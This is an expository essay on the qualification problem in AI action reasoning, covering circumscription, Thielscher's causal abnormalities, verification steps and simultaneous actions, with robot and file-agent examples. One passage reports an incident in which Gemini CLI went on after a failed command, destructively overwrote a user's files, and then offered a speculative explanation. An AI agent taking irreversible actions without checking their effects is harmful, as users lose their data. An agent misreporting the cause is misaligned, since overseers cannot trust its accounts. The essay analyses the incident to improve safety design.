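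McCarthy's paper applied circumscription to a predicate "prevents", with which he listed things that could get in the way of a move, such as a block being too heavy. In 1986 he turned to minimising abnormality in general. For Robbie, this means circumscribing Ab. Suppose the robot knows that A is on the table and that A and B have nothing on top of them. Nothing in this requires an abnormality, so Ab is false of everything in every minimal model, and Robbie concludes that it can move A onto B. The designers can then add general knowledge about obstacles:

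```
GluedToTable(x, s)  →  Ab(Movable(x), s)
```

Robbie still concludes that it can move A, because it has no reason to think there is any glue. But if it learns GluedToTable(A, S0), every model contains Ab(Movable(A), S0), and it withdraws that conclusion without anyone having to revise the precondition of Move.

With this default, the robot does not have to inspect every block, but the program may still have to reason about every obstacle. Thielscher points out that a reasoner may assume normality only if the assumption is consistent with its whole knowledge base, and that an ordinary theorem prover checks this by going through all the obstacles listed there. This is the computational part of the problem that Ginsberg and Smith described, and Thielscher leaves it open.

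### When the glue fails for no reason

Robbie can also glue blocks to the table:

```
Poss(GlueToTable(r, x), s)  ↔  On(x, Table, s) ∧ Clear(x, s) ∧ Has(r, Glue, s)
                               ∧ ¬Ab(Usable(Glue), s)
                               ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)
                               ∧ ¬Ab(Movable(x), s)

Poss(GlueToTable(r, x), s)  →  GluedToTable(x, Do(GlueToTable(r, x), s))
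```

Suppose that in situation S0 Robbie has glue, block A is on the table, and blocks A and B are clear. Let S1 be the situation after Robbie glues A to the table. We would expect that Robbie can move A onto B or glue A to the table in S0, but cannot move A in S1. Circumscription yields none of these predictions. Lifschitz discovered this defect in 1987, and Thielscher proves that it occurs in this blocks example.

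The proof first shows that every model must contain at least one abnormality. If nothing is abnormal in S0, Robbie can glue A to the table. A is then stuck in S1, which makes Ab(Movable(A), S1) true. This is the only abnormality in the expected model. In another model, A is already immovable in S0 for no reason. Robbie therefore cannot glue it, there is no glue on it in S1, and nothing else has to be abnormal. This model also contains exactly one abnormality and is just as minimal as the expected one. Thielscher calls such models anomalous. There are two more, one in which the gripper fails and one in which the glue is unusable.

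| The only abnormality | Move A in S0 | Glue A in S0 | Move A in S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable in S1 | possible | possible | impossible |
| A is immovable in S0 | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper fails in S0 | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue is unusable in S0 | possible | impossible | possible |

The last column assumes that failed attempts leave the blocks where they were. Every column contains both answers, so a reasoner that accepts only what is true in all minimal models reaches no conclusion about any of the three actions. The possibility of gluing A later stops Robbie from concluding that it can move A now, even if Robbie does not intend to use the glue.

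Circumscription compares models by their abnormalities and ignores what caused them. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) gives the same car example. Somebody tries to put a potato in the tail pipe and then turns the key. Minimising abnormalities permits the conclusion that the potato was unexpectedly too heavy to lift, so the engine starts. The fault resembles the Yale Shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott published in 1987. A hunter loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey. If the reasoner assumes that as little as possible changes, then in one of its models the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey survives.

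### A safety interlock

The anomalous model is more worrying when the blocked action is a dangerous one. Suppose a technician has to reach into a machine and first puts a padlock on its power switch. A designer who follows the pattern of the glue might write

```
Poss(Lock(m), s)   ↔  ¬Ab(Usable(Padlock), s)
Poss(Lock(m), s)   →  Locked(m, Do(Lock(m), s))
Locked(m, s)       →  Ab(Startable(m), s)
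Poss(Start(m), s)  ↔  ¬Ab(Startable(m), s)
```

In one minimal model, the padlock works and the machine cannot start. In another, the padlock is defective for no reason and the machine can start. So a planner cannot conclude from these axioms that the machine will not start after the technician locks the switch. If the planner must prove this before sending her in, it will never send her. If it accepts any one minimal model, it may choose the one with the defective padlock and drop the lock from the plan, because the lock achieves nothing in that model.

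The planner's uncertainty about the padlock comes from how the designer classified the lock's effect, not from the fact that padlocks sometimes fail. Suppose the designer had instead made ¬Locked(m, s) an ordinary precondition of Start(m) and left out the rule that a locked machine is abnormal. Then a model without any abnormality would exist, and the planner would infer that the padlock works and the machine will not start, even though the padlock and the machine are the same as before.

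As a partial remedy, this also suggests writing known obstacles as ordinary preconditions and keeping Ab for the rest. That works for the lock, because anyone about to start a machine ought to know whether there is a lock on the switch, but not for the potato, because the driver would have to check the tail pipe before every drive.

### Assuming away causes

Thielscher's repair distinguishes the immovable block in S1, which has an explanation, from the sudden failure of the glue in S0, which has none. His reasoner assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start and that nothing becomes abnormal later unless something causes it. This default applies to unexplained causes, while an abnormality that an action causes counts as one of the action's effects.

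Thielscher turns abnormalities into fluents with a second argument that names the cause. Gluing A to the table makes Ab(Movable(A), Glued) true, and this fact persists like any other. If Robbie glues A, moves other blocks and then comes back, A is still immovable. If somebody scrapes off the glue, this abnormality disappears, but any other reason for A to be immovable remains.

An outside event can also make something abnormal at any moment. ExogCaused(Ab(x, Exog), s) means that such an event affects x in situation s. Thielscher assumes that these events do not happen, using a default rule of a kind that Reiter introduced in 1980:

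```
If ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x, Exog), s) is consistent with what the agent knows,
conclude ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x, Exog), s).
```

A similar rule covers abnormalities in S0, and another has the agent assume that no outside event removes an abnormality. An agent that applies as many of these rules as it can without contradicting itself reaches a set of conclusions called an extension.

In the glue example, the agent can apply all the rules, so there is only one extension. Nothing is abnormal in S0, so Robbie can both move A and glue it. Gluing it causes Ab(Movable(A), Glued) in S1, so Robbie cannot move it afterwards. These are the three common-sense predictions. The abnormality in S1 no longer competes with the others, because no default rule would remove it. With the same repair, the planner concludes that the padlock works and that the machine will not start.

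That conclusion still rests on a default assumption. The repair removes a doubt unrelated to padlocks without adding a better-founded one. Thielscher's method guarantees sensible predictions as long as every abnormality that occurs has a known cause. Vo and Foo, whose own approach appears below, remark that his combination of circumscription and default rules might still cause other anomalies.

Shoham had earlier proposed minimising abnormalities in order of time, so that the agent assumes they happen as late as possible. This also gives the right answer for the glue, because the unexplained failures come before the immovable block. The method fails when an action has an uncertain outcome. Thielscher's 1996 paper describes a car in a neighbourhood where somebody puts potatoes in tail pipes, so the pipe may or may not be clogged after a wait. A reasoner that postpones abnormalities concludes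 that the pipe is clear, although it has been told that the pipe may be clogged.

Thielscher's own method handles such cases well. Suppose Robbie can expose its glue to the air, which either dries the glue out or changes nothing. Before the exposure, Robbie concludes that it can glue A to the table. Afterwards, it cannot conclude either that it can or that it can't. The default doesn't rule out drying, because the exposure could have caused it, so a careful robot that needs its glue will leave it sealed.

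The file agent needs this behaviour. Suppose a weekly clean-up job may damage the backups. After the job runs, the agent can no longer conclude that the backup of Report is readable, and if deletion depends on that conclusion, the agent does not delete the file. This works only if the designers knew that the job might damage the backups and included that damage among its possible effects.

### Explaining a surprise

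The same rules help an agent find out what went wrong. Suppose Robbie sees that A and B are clear, tries to move A onto B, and fails. The precondition axiom implies that either the block or the gripper is abnormal. Robbie can assume that the gripper is fine and blame the block, or the other way round. Only one of them is at fault in each of these two kinds of extension, so Robbie concludes that exactly one is. If it has already moved other blocks without trouble, it also considers that an outside event may have caused the fault in the meantime.

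Such a conclusion does not help Robbie much in deciding what to do next. A designer often knows more, for instance that toy blocks are made so that people can move them. Thielscher lets the designer rank the default rules, so that Robbie gives up the assumption about the gripper before the assumption about the block. Robbie then prefers the explanation that the gripper has failed. The ranking can be partial, and in this example Robbie has no preference about when the gripper failed.

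Some failures have no lasting cause. If a block slips out of the gripper, the block may be slippery, or the slip may have been an accident. Thielscher ranks one accident as more plausible than a slippery block, and a slippery block as more plausible than two accidents in a row. So after the first failure, Robbie predicts that a second attempt will succeed. If that attempt also fails, Robbie concludes that it cannot carry the block. A ranking of individual rules cannot express this preference, because an accident's rank depends on how many there have been, so Thielscher ranks sets of rules.

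An action may also fail without any known abnormality to explain it. A driver may rule out every cause she can think of and still be unable to start the car. Thielscher's earlier paper calls these failures "miraculous", and the agent accepts one only after ruling out every ordinary explanation.

### Three other approaches

Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, present a logic called TAL-Q that gives each action an enabling fluent, which is true unless something makes it false. In their main example, set at an airport, Boris has a gun in his pocket, which makes the enabling fluent for boarding false, so he cannot board. Dimiter is drunk, and the security staff may or may not notice, so the rule about drunkenness only suspends the default and leaves open whether he boards. This resembles Thielscher's treatment of the drying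 glue, but TAL-Q also allows actions that take time and overlap. It is weaker than Thielscher's approach at working back from a failed action to its cause, a problem Kvarnström and Doherty do not claim to have solved. Thielscher's abnormalities also last until something removes them, whereas an enabling fluent becomes true again as soon as the condition that made it false has passed. If a failed read test makes the enabling fluent for deleting Report false at the moment of the test, the agent may delete the file a moment later, unless the designers have also added a persistent fluent that records the damage.

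Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, combines solutions to the frame problem and the qualification problem using a more structured form of circumscription, Lifschitz's nested abnormality theories. As *Nested Abnormality Theories* explains, axioms in these theories can contain groups of further axioms, and circumscription is applied separately at each level. McCarthy's method puts all abnormalities into one pool, which is why an unexplained failure of the glue can make up for an explained failure of the move. With nesting, a designer can have the reasoner settle one question before it minimises anything else. The method may need a lot of computation, since Cadoli et al. (2001), in *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Abnormality Theories*, proved that reasoning with nested theories is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem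 that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Cadoli et al. also found that the nesting itself adds to the difficulty, though some restricted cases are easier.

Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, make the reasoner's assumptions explicit. For each fact that an action might bring about, there is one assumption that no unlisted obstacle prevents it and another that the fact persists once it is true. Assumptions can conflict. If gluing A works, a later attempt to move A fails, so the assumption that the gluing works counts against the assumption that the move will. Vo and Foo propose a policy for resolving such conflicts, and they add dummy actions to represent events that the reasoner does not know about. They attach assumptions to facts because an action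 can fail in one respect and succeed in others. A shot at somebody in a bullet-proof vest, for example, still makes a noise and empties the cartridge. They criticise Thielscher for attaching obstacles to whole actions, but this is not quite fair, since he also allows abnormalities that change only what an action does (weak qualifications). Explicit assumptions are useful for safety because a person could read them before the agent carried out a plan. A plan to delete Report, for example, would come with the assumption that the backup step had produced a usable backup.

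### When a wrong guess costs a file

If Robbie wrongly assumes that it can move a block, it notices at once and loses a few seconds. The file agent can use the same logic. Let Ab(Readable(f), s) mean that something unusual has made the backup of f unreadable, and let the designers write

```
Permitted(Delete(f), s)  ↔  OnDisk(f, s) ∧ BackedUp(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(Readable(f), s)
```

The condition belongs in Permitted, not Poss, because it is a rule of conduct. Kvarnström and Doherty make a similar distinction. In one of their examples, an emperor has forbidden his robot to paint blocks yellow. They prefer a model that predicts the block will turn yellow and sets a "fault" fluent to true.

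The agent knows of nothing wrong with the backup of Report, so it assumes that the backup is readable and deletes the file. Thielscher's repair makes no difference here because no action of the agent has caused an abnormality, so the agent still assumes that there is none. If the backup is in fact unreadable, the agent finds out when somebody tries to restore the report. It will then reasonably infer that the backup was unreadable from the start or that an outside event damaged it, and it may even rank the two explanations, but the report will already be lost.

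An agent that acts on a false default assumption will learn of the error only if the action produces evidence of it. Successfully deleting a file produces no evidence about whether its backup works. If the backup drive is faulty, the agent may go on to delete every other file whose only backup is on that drive, with the same confidence each time.

The default also ignores how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that one move in a thousand fails and that one backup in a thousand is unreadable. The logic treats these abnormalities the same way. Over a thousand moves and a thousand deletions, the robot will have to repeat about one move and the agent will permanently destroy about one file. Thielscher's rankings do not help, because they order explanations by likelihood.

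An agent that empties a trash folder of a thousand files relies on all thousand backups being readable. It concludes this from the assumption that each backup is readable. If each has a 0.999 probability of being readable and failures are independent, the probability that all of them are readable is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The agent's conclusion is therefore probably false, even though each assumption is very likely true.

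McCarthy rejected the idea of replacing defaults with probabilities. He argued that people who hear the puzzle about the river do not assign a low probability to sea monsters, because the possibility does not occur to them, and that they need a picture of the normal situation before they can assign probabilities to anything. This is a convincing reason to rely on defaults for dangers that nobody has thought of, but not for dangers that somebody has already written down. An unreadable backup, for example, is a familiar danger whose frequency designers can often estimate.

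The best defense of default assumptions is that an agent cannot act without assuming something. Suppose the designers require proof that the backup is readable, and the agent obtains it by reading the backup. The agent still assumes that the program it used reports errors correctly, that it read the backup of the current version rather than last month's, and that nothing will happen to the drive between the test and the deletion. The designers can make each assumption a precondition with its own test, but every new test relies on further assumptions. Refusing to delete anything is not safe either, because a full disk may prevent the next backup.

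The reply is right that every plan rests on some default assumptions, but that doesn't mean an agent should treat them all alike. McCarthy considered circumscription a rule of inference only in puzzles and "a rule of conjecture" in life. He noted that a program that has based a plan on such a conjecture might carry it out immediately or might look for further facts first. It makes sense for a robot moving toy blocks to go ahead, but before an irreversible deletion an agent should look for further facts about the dangers its designers have named. None of the formalisms described here distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones, so the designers have to supply that distinction.

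## Actions that run but have the wrong effects

The robot Robbie cannot lift a block that is glued to the table. It can lift a slippery block, but the block falls out of the gripper before it reaches its destination. Thielscher calls the glue a strong qualification, because it makes the move impossible, and the slipperiness a weak qualification, because the move still happens but has different effects than usual. A weak qualification can remove some of the usual effects, add new ones, or both. The slippery block leaves its old place as expected but ends up on the table instead of at its destination, so one usual effect is missing and a new one is added.

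The two kinds of qualification sit in different formulas. A strong one belongs in the precondition axiom, like Ab(Movable(u), s) in the axiom for Move. A weak one belongs among the conditions of the axiom that describes the effects. In simplified form:

```
Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Transportable(u), s)
        →  On(u, w) replaces On(u, v)

Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ∧ Ab(Transportable(u), s)
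        →  On(u, Table) replaces On(u, v)    if v ≠ Table
           nothing changes                   if v = Table
```

Robbie assumes by default that blocks are transportable, so it predicts that A will be on C after the move. If the move was possible and A is not on C, Robbie infers that A is slippery and lies on the table. Thielscher shows that this inference needs no default assumption, because under these axioms a move can go wrong in only one way. The conclusion could therefore be false if the designer missed another way for a move to go wrong.

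Kvarnström and Doherty set out four assumptions a designer might make about an action whose qualification holds. It may have no effect, it may have effects that the designer knows, it may change things in unknown ways while it runs, or it may start unknown chains of events that continue afterwards. Their own logic covers the cases with no effect or a known one, and so does the slippery block. An unknown chain of events is the worst case for safety, and these formulas cannot describe it. (Their terms also differ from Thielscher's. They call a qualification strong if the action certainly fails and weak if it may fail.)

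Whether a qualification is strong or weak also depends on what counts as the action. In one version of their airport story, anyone who tries to board with a gun goes to jail. Boris cannot board, but he can try to, and trying has an effect he did not want. For a software agent, the natural unit is the command, and an operating system will start almost any command. If a backup command copies half a file and stops, it makes little sense to say that nothing happened because the backup was impossible.

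### One accident, then a lasting cause

A block can also fall without being slippery. Thielscher calls a failure that does not normally recur an accident, and adds a condition to the axiom for the usual effect:

```
Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Transportable(u), s)
        ∧ ¬Accident(Move(r, u, v, w), s)
        →  On(u, w) replaces On(u, v)
```

Ab(Transportable(u)) is a fluent, so a slippery block stays slippery until something changes it. An accident is specific to one action in one situation and does not persist. Robbie also assumes by default that accidents do not happen, and Thielscher assumes that earlier actions never cause them.

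His ranking of explanations amounts to a rule of retrying once and then suspecting a lasting cause. After a second drop, Robbie concludes that the block was slippery from the start. It rejects the more elaborate explanation that the first drop was an accident and something made the block slippery before the second.

Whether this is a good rule depends on the frequencies. Let p be the probability that Robbie drops a normal block, and q the probability that a block is slippery and always falls. After one drop, the two explanations have weights of roughly p and q, and after two drops, roughly p² and q. The rule is right when

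p² < q < p

If Robbie accidentally drops a block with probability p = 0.01 and a block is slippery with probability q = 0.001, a slippery block is ten times as likely as two accidents, so Robbie should give up after the second drop. With a clumsier gripper, p = 0.1, two accidents are ten times as likely as a slippery block, and Robbie should try again. Thielscher's method can handle this because the designer ranks sets of accidents and could set the limit higher, but doing so requires knowing roughly how often each kind of failure occurs.

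### Ordinary and protective actions

Here, an action is protective if the agent performs it to make another action safe, as when the file agent backs up a file before deleting it. All other actions are ordinary. A qualification has different consequences for the two kinds.

| | Strong qualification | Weak qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action, such as moving files into a folder | The files stay where they are and the agent misses its goal. | The command runs, but some files replace others. Every listed precondition may have been true. |
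| Protective action, such as backing up a file | There is no copy. This is dangerous if the agent deletes the file anyway, or if the disk is failing. | The command ends normally, but the copy is unreadable. The agent believes that the file is safe and deletes it. |

A strong qualification is usually a nuisance when it blocks an ordinary action. When it blocks a protective action, the agent can still avoid causing harm by not taking the action that needed protection. Weak qualifications are worse because the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong.

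A case from July 2025 involves two of the four cells. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a Google tool that runs commands on the user's computer, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, he reported that the command to create the folder failed, that the tool continued as if the folder existed, and that the moves overwrote all but one file. Because the folder didn't exist, each move renamed a file to the folder's name and replaced any file that already had it. The surviving file was the last one moved, according to Slashdot's summary of his account.

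Creating the folder was a protective step because the folder would have kept the files apart, although the tool probably had no description of the step as protective. The step failed, and the moves then ran without their usual effects. The evidence is one user's account, and it is unclear whether the tool misread an error message or received none. The tool's output, quoted by Slashdot, attributed the loss to a command that "likely failed silently", but this is a guess.

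### Adding the condition to the list

An obvious remedy is to turn a known weak qualification into a precondition. Regression does this for conditional effects as well as simple ones. A fact p holds after an action if the action adds it, or if p held already and the action does not delete it:

Regress(p, a) = AddCond(p, a) ∨ (p ∧ ¬DelCond(p, a))

Here AddCond(p, a) is the condition under which a adds p, and DelCond(p, a) is the condition under which a deletes it. Let MoveTo(f, d) be the command that moves file f into folder d, and let g be another file that must stay on the disk. The move removes g if there is no folder d and g has the name d, and it never adds g, so

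```
Regress(OnDisk(g), MoveTo(f, d))
    = false ∨ (OnDisk(g) ∧ ¬(¬Folder(d) ∧ Named(g, d)))
    = OnDisk(g) ∧ (Folder(d) ∨ ¬Named(g, d))
```

The move is safe for g if the folder exists or g does not have the folder's name. In a case like Gupta's, this condition allows the first move, because no file has the folder's name yet, but forbids the second, which would destroy the first file.

Like the backup rule, the condition belongs in Permitted and not in Poss, because the command runs whether or not the folder exists.

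Even the right condition fails if the agent tests it against the wrong facts. After a planner applies the action that creates a folder, its state contains Folder(d), whether or not the folder was created on disk. If it wasn't, the condition still holds in the planner's state, so the agent performs the second move.

The derivation also works only if the designer has described what happens when the folder is missing. If the model contains only the usual effect, regression returns OnDisk(g), which is already true, and the planner does not detect the danger. Even a description that covers the missing folder is incomplete, because if the folder exists and already holds a file with the same name as f, some versions of the command will replace that file. The designer can add that condition too, but the move may have other effects that the description still omits.

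A general condition, that nothing is abnormal about the move, covers every case in principle, but the agent would satisfy it by default.

Kvarnström and Doherty describe the practical compromise of adding a rare qualification to an action's description after a failure reveals it, so that the agent avoids the action when the condition arises again. A robot can learn about slippery blocks this way by dropping a few. When actions are irreversible, somebody suffers a loss before each new qualification is added, though if designers share the qualifications among many agents, one loss may be enough to teach them all.

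### Looking at the result afterwards

The agent can instead act and then check what happened. Martin and Thielscher's *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX* presents a planner that does this. It plans on the assumption that nothing unusual will interfere, and monitors each action as the robot carries it out. If an action fails or lacks an intended effect, the planner tries giving up one default assumption at a time, starting with the most likely fault, until it finds a fault that explains all the observations so far. It adds this fault to its description of the state and plans again. If nothing goes wrong, the planner does no reasoning about faults.

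Martin and Thielscher tested the program on a LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices. The floor plan was a piece of cardboard with black lines for the tracks and bright markers for the offices. In their scenario, the robot missed a marker and detected a problem only much later. The program then inferred that the robot had missed the marker, worked out where it was, and found a new plan. This is impressive for an error detected so late, though the demonstration covers one small domain with two kinds of abnormality.

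The late discovery did no harm because a robot in the wrong place can drive to the right one. If the agent deletes Report and then finds that the copy is unreadable, no plan can restore Report.

Checking afterwards can still limit the damage when harm builds up over several steps. In Gupta's case, the first move probably destroyed nothing, because it left a file under the wrong name and the tool could have renamed it. A check at that point, or after the command that should have created the folder, would have saved the other files. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) treats the incident as a warning about assistants without "robust error-checking".

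After a move, the agent should check that the file is in the new folder. Checking only that it has left its old location would miss the error, since that was true of every file Gupta lost. Neither check would detect an unrelated change made by the same command, because both cover only the effects the agent expected.

### Requiring the result and not the attempt

For a protective action, the agent can check the effect while there is still time to do something about it. The original model has a weakness here, because Backup(f) adds BackedUp(f) as soon as the planner applies it. The agent may then delete the file because it has run a backup command, whether or not the command produced a usable copy. The designers can separate the attempt from the result:

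```
Backup(f)
  Precondition:  OnDisk(f)
  Add list:      CopyMade(f)

Verify(f)
  Precondition:  OnDisk(f), CopyMade(f)
  Add list:      Verified(f)    if the copy, read back, matches the file
                 (nothing)      otherwise

Delete(f)
  Precondition:  OnDisk(f), Verified(f)
  Delete list:   OnDisk(f)
  Add list:      Deleted(f)
```

CopyMade(f) means only that the backup command has run. The planner cannot predict the outcome of Verify(f), so its plan needs a branch where the agent deletes the file if the copy matches and does something else if it does not. Only Verify(f) may add Verified(f), or the planner could satisfy the condition without checking the copy. Every action that changes the file or its copy has to remove Verified(f), since the check applied to the old versions. Changes that the agent did not cause need separate treatment.

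The same idea applies to the technician and the padlock. The planner should require that the machine does not start, not merely that she has fitted the lock. She can press the start button after fitting the lock and before reaching in. If the padlock is defective, the machine starts while nobody is in danger. Some protective devices cannot be tested this way. Fully testing a fire extinguisher empties it, so one has to rely on tests of others from the same batch.

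Verification can also be unreliable. If one copy in a thousand is bad and the test misses one bad copy in a hundred, about one deletion in 100,000 relies on a bad copy that passed the test. But the miss rate has to be measured on bad copies, and the fault that spoils a copy may also spoil the test. For example, an operating system often keeps recently written data in memory. If the backup drive has failed to store the file, a program that reads the copy back at once may receive the data from memory and find a match. Reading the copy from another machine is a better test because it does not depend on the same memory.

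A match also shows only that the copy and the original agree on whatever the program compared. If Report was already damaged when the agent copied it, the copy will match the damaged file, and the agent may then replace an older, undamaged backup with the damaged copy.

### Which steps an agent can repeat

When verification fails, the agent can make another copy and try again. The theory of planning with uncertain outcomes defines precisely when retrying is a solution. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) defines a policy as a rule that assigns actions to states. A policy is strong cyclic if, from every state it can lead to, following it can still reach the goal. Such a policy may revisit states, but it reaches the goal with probability 1 under the fairness assumption that if the agent performs an action in a state infinitely often, every possible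 outcome also occurs infinitely often.

*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) contrasts fair actions with adversarial ones, whose outcomes may go against the agent every time. Moving a block that falls only by accident is fair, so retrying will eventually succeed, whereas moving a slippery block is adversarial because it falls every time. The agent cannot tell from one failure which kind of action it faces, and Thielscher's rule is a way to decide when to stop assuming fairness.

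Fairness does not guarantee that the agent reaches its goal if one of an action's outcomes is irreversible. Suppose the goal is that the file Report is off the disk and a readable copy exists. If the agent deletes the file without verifying the copy, it may end up with no file and no readable copy, and no action leads from that state to the goal. A strong cyclic policy therefore cannot include that deletion. If the goal were only Deleted(Report), the same state would count as success, so the planner rules out the loss only if the goal or a rule mentions the copy.

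Repeating an action can also add to the risk. Suppose Robbie works near a glass, and each attempt to move a block has a 1% chance of knocking the glass over and breaking it. Over twenty attempts, the chance of breaking the glass is about 18%, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. Dropping the block only wastes time, because Robbie can try again, but trying again can't repair the glass.

An agent may also retry an action that has already worked. Suppose it runs a command to delete the oldest file in a folder, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. If the agent treats this as an accident and repeats the command, it deletes a second file. Before retrying, the agent has to check whether the first attempt had any effect.

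The file agent can repeat Backup and Verify until the copy matches, and then delete the file. This policy is strong cyclic as long as backups fail only by accident. If they keep failing, the drive may be faulty, and the agent should use another one or ask for help. Retries must also be harmless. If each new backup overwrites the last, a failed attempt can destroy a good older copy, so the agent should write the new copy beside the old one and remove the old one only after verifying the new one.

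## Simultaneous actions and outside events

Verified(Report) means that the copy matched the original when the agent compared them. If a colleague adds a page to the original a second later, Verified(Report) stays in the agent's state because none of the agent's own actions has removed it. The agent then deletes the only version that contains the new page, even though the check was correct and the deletion worked as usual.

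Outside events, which are changes the agent did not cause, can defeat a safety precondition in two ways. An event can make a condition false between the check and the action, as the colleague's edit does. An event can also coincide with the action, and the two together can have a result that neither has alone. A faster check reduces the danger from events before the action but does not prevent joint effects, because the condition may hold right up to the moment of the action.

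### The gap between check and action

Let λ be the rate at which other people edit a file, and δ the time between the check and the deletion. If edits arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability that none falls in the gap is exp(−λδ). For n deletions, each with its own gap, the probabilities multiply to exp(−nλδ), so the probability of losing at least one edit is

P = 1 − exp(−nλδ)

Suppose people edit each file once a day on average and the gap is two seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so about one deletion in 43,000 loses an edit. Over 10,000 deletions, nλδ is 20,000/86,400, or about 0.23, and P is about 21%.

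The formula assumes that edits are independent of one another and of the agent's activity, but in an office they often are not. If people edit files only during an eight-hour working day and the agent runs during the same hours, λ is three times the daily average during the run, and P rises to about 50%. If the agent runs at night, P is close to zero. The agent can also provoke edits. If it tells each owner that it is about to delete a file, some will open the file at once to save something in it.

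The order of work matters even more. Suppose the agent checks one file every two seconds. If it deletes each file right after checking it, it will probably lose nothing. If it checks all 10,000 files before deleting any, more than five hours will pass between checking and deleting the earliest files, and people will have edited about 1,070 of the files since their checks.

The gap continues after the action starts. Kvarnström and Doherty point out that somebody could put a potato in the tail pipe after the driver has begun to start the car. Deleting a large folder may take minutes, and a colleague can save new work in it during that time, so δ has to extend until the file in question is gone.

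Some outside events happen at known times, and a planner can schedule actions around them. PDDL 2.2 lets a designer list the times at which a fact becomes true or false. Gerevini, Saetti and Serina (2006), in *An Approach to Temporal Planning and Scheduling*, give the example of a fuel station that is open from 8 to 12 and from 15 to 20. Their planner, LPG-td, fits actions into such windows. In one of their examples, an action that takes 15 units of time must wait for two others, which start together and take 50 and 70. It also needs a condition that holds from 25 to 50 and from 75 to 125. The other actions are finished at 70, but the condition is false until 75, so the planner starts the action then and the plan ends at 90.

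If a synchronisation program rewrites files between 2 and 3 a.m. every night, the file agent can schedule its checks and deletions for other times. PDDL 2.2 allows a timetable only for facts that no action can change. The agent can change BackedUp(f), so the designer has to add a new fluent, such as QuietHours, to represent the schedule. A timetable cannot represent edits that colleagues make whenever they like.

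### Two safe actions with an unsafe result

A lift holds 100 kg, and two robots weigh 60 kg each. The precondition of Enter(r) is that the load in the lift plus the weight of r is at most 100 kg. The lift is empty, so the precondition holds for each robot (0 + 60 is less than 100), and both enter at the same moment. The load is now 120 kg. If one of them had entered earlier, the other would have computed 60 + 60 and stayed outside.

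The backup rule has the same weakness. It requires BackedUp(f) before Delete(f), and OnDisk(f) before ClearBackup(f). Suppose the file agent looks after the disk, another program looks after the backup server, and Report is in both places. Both preconditions hold. If the two programs act at once, each removes the copy that made the other's action safe, and no copy is left. Regression confirms that no precondition could make the combination safe. Writing a & b for doing a and b at the same time,

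```
Regress(BackedUp(f) ∨ OnDisk(f), Delete(f) & ClearBackup(f))
    = false ∨ false
    = false
```

Two actions that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. For example, two purchases can together exceed a spending limit if both check it before either is recorded.

Some actions are safe only when performed at the same time. In an example from Gelfond, Lifschitz and Rabinov, a bowl full of soup is on a table. Lifting only the left side or only the right side spills the soup, but lifting both sides at once raises the bowl without spilling any. A safety precondition applied to each lift separately would forbid both, so the agent could not pick up the bowl safely.

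Designers cannot go through every combination of actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ possible joint actions, nearly ten million. Most have no effects beyond those of the individual actions, so it makes sense to describe actions one at a time and list the exceptions.

### Describing joint effects

In the situation calculus, the function Do(a, s) takes only one action at a time. Lin and Shoham (1992) report that Gelfond and his co-authors added an operator "+", so that a + b means doing a and b simultaneously. Lin and Shoham also mention replacing the function with a relation RES(a, s1, s2), which is true if s2 is one of the situations that can result from doing a in s1, possibly along with other actions. The relation suits an agent that does not know what others are doing, which can treat a as safe only if every such s2 is safe.

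The event calculus takes a different approach, recording which events happen at which times and deriving what holds in between. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses formulas such as Initiates(a, f, t), which means that fluent f starts to hold after event a at time t, and Terminates(a, f, t), which means that it stops. A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. For simultaneous events he adds the symbol & and the formula Cancels(a, b, f), which means that a prevents a simultaneous b from having its effect on f. The soup bowl then needs five formulas:

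```
Initiates(LiftLeft, Spilled, t)
Initiates(LiftRight, Spilled, t)
Terminates(LiftLeft & LiftRight, OnTable, t)
Cancels(LiftLeft, LiftRight, Spilled)
Cancels(LiftRight, LiftLeft, Spilled)
```

Suppose the bowl is on the table, nothing has spilled, and both lifts happen at time 10. Each lift would initiate Spilled, but the other cancels that effect, so Spilled never starts to hold. The joint event LiftLeft & LiftRight also happens at time 10 and terminates OnTable, so at time 20 the bowl is off the table and the soup is still in it.

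One event cancels another only if both start and end at the same times. If the right hand is a tenth of a second late, these formulas do not cancel the spill, though a real bowl would not spill with so short a delay.

A designer could treat the lift similarly and write that Enter(r1) & Enter(r2) initiates Overloaded if the two robots weigh more than 100 kg. This rule misses three robots of 40 kg each, because any two of them weigh only 80 kg. It is better to let each event change only which robots are in the lift, and to derive the overload from the total:

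```
HoldsAt(Overloaded, t)  ↔  the robots r with HoldsAt(In(r), t)
                           weigh more than 100 kg in total
```

This constraint covers any number of robots. Shanahan finds such constraints most useful when the fluents that events change directly, such as In(r), are clearly separated from the fluents derived from them, such as Overloaded.

Allen and Ferguson (1997), in *Actions and Events in Interval Temporal Logic*, describe what holds over stretches of time. In their logic, a property holds over an interval, an event occupies an interval, and intervals can overlap or contain one another. They also distinguish an attempt to do something from the event that the attempt brings about. The outcome of an attempt can therefore depend on what else is going on at the time. For a door with a spring latch, a simplified rule would be

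```
Try(Pull(door), t1) ∧ HandleDown(door, t2) ∧ During(t1, t2)
        →  an event of the door opening occurs
```

Pulling opens the door only if somebody keeps the handle down throughout the pull.

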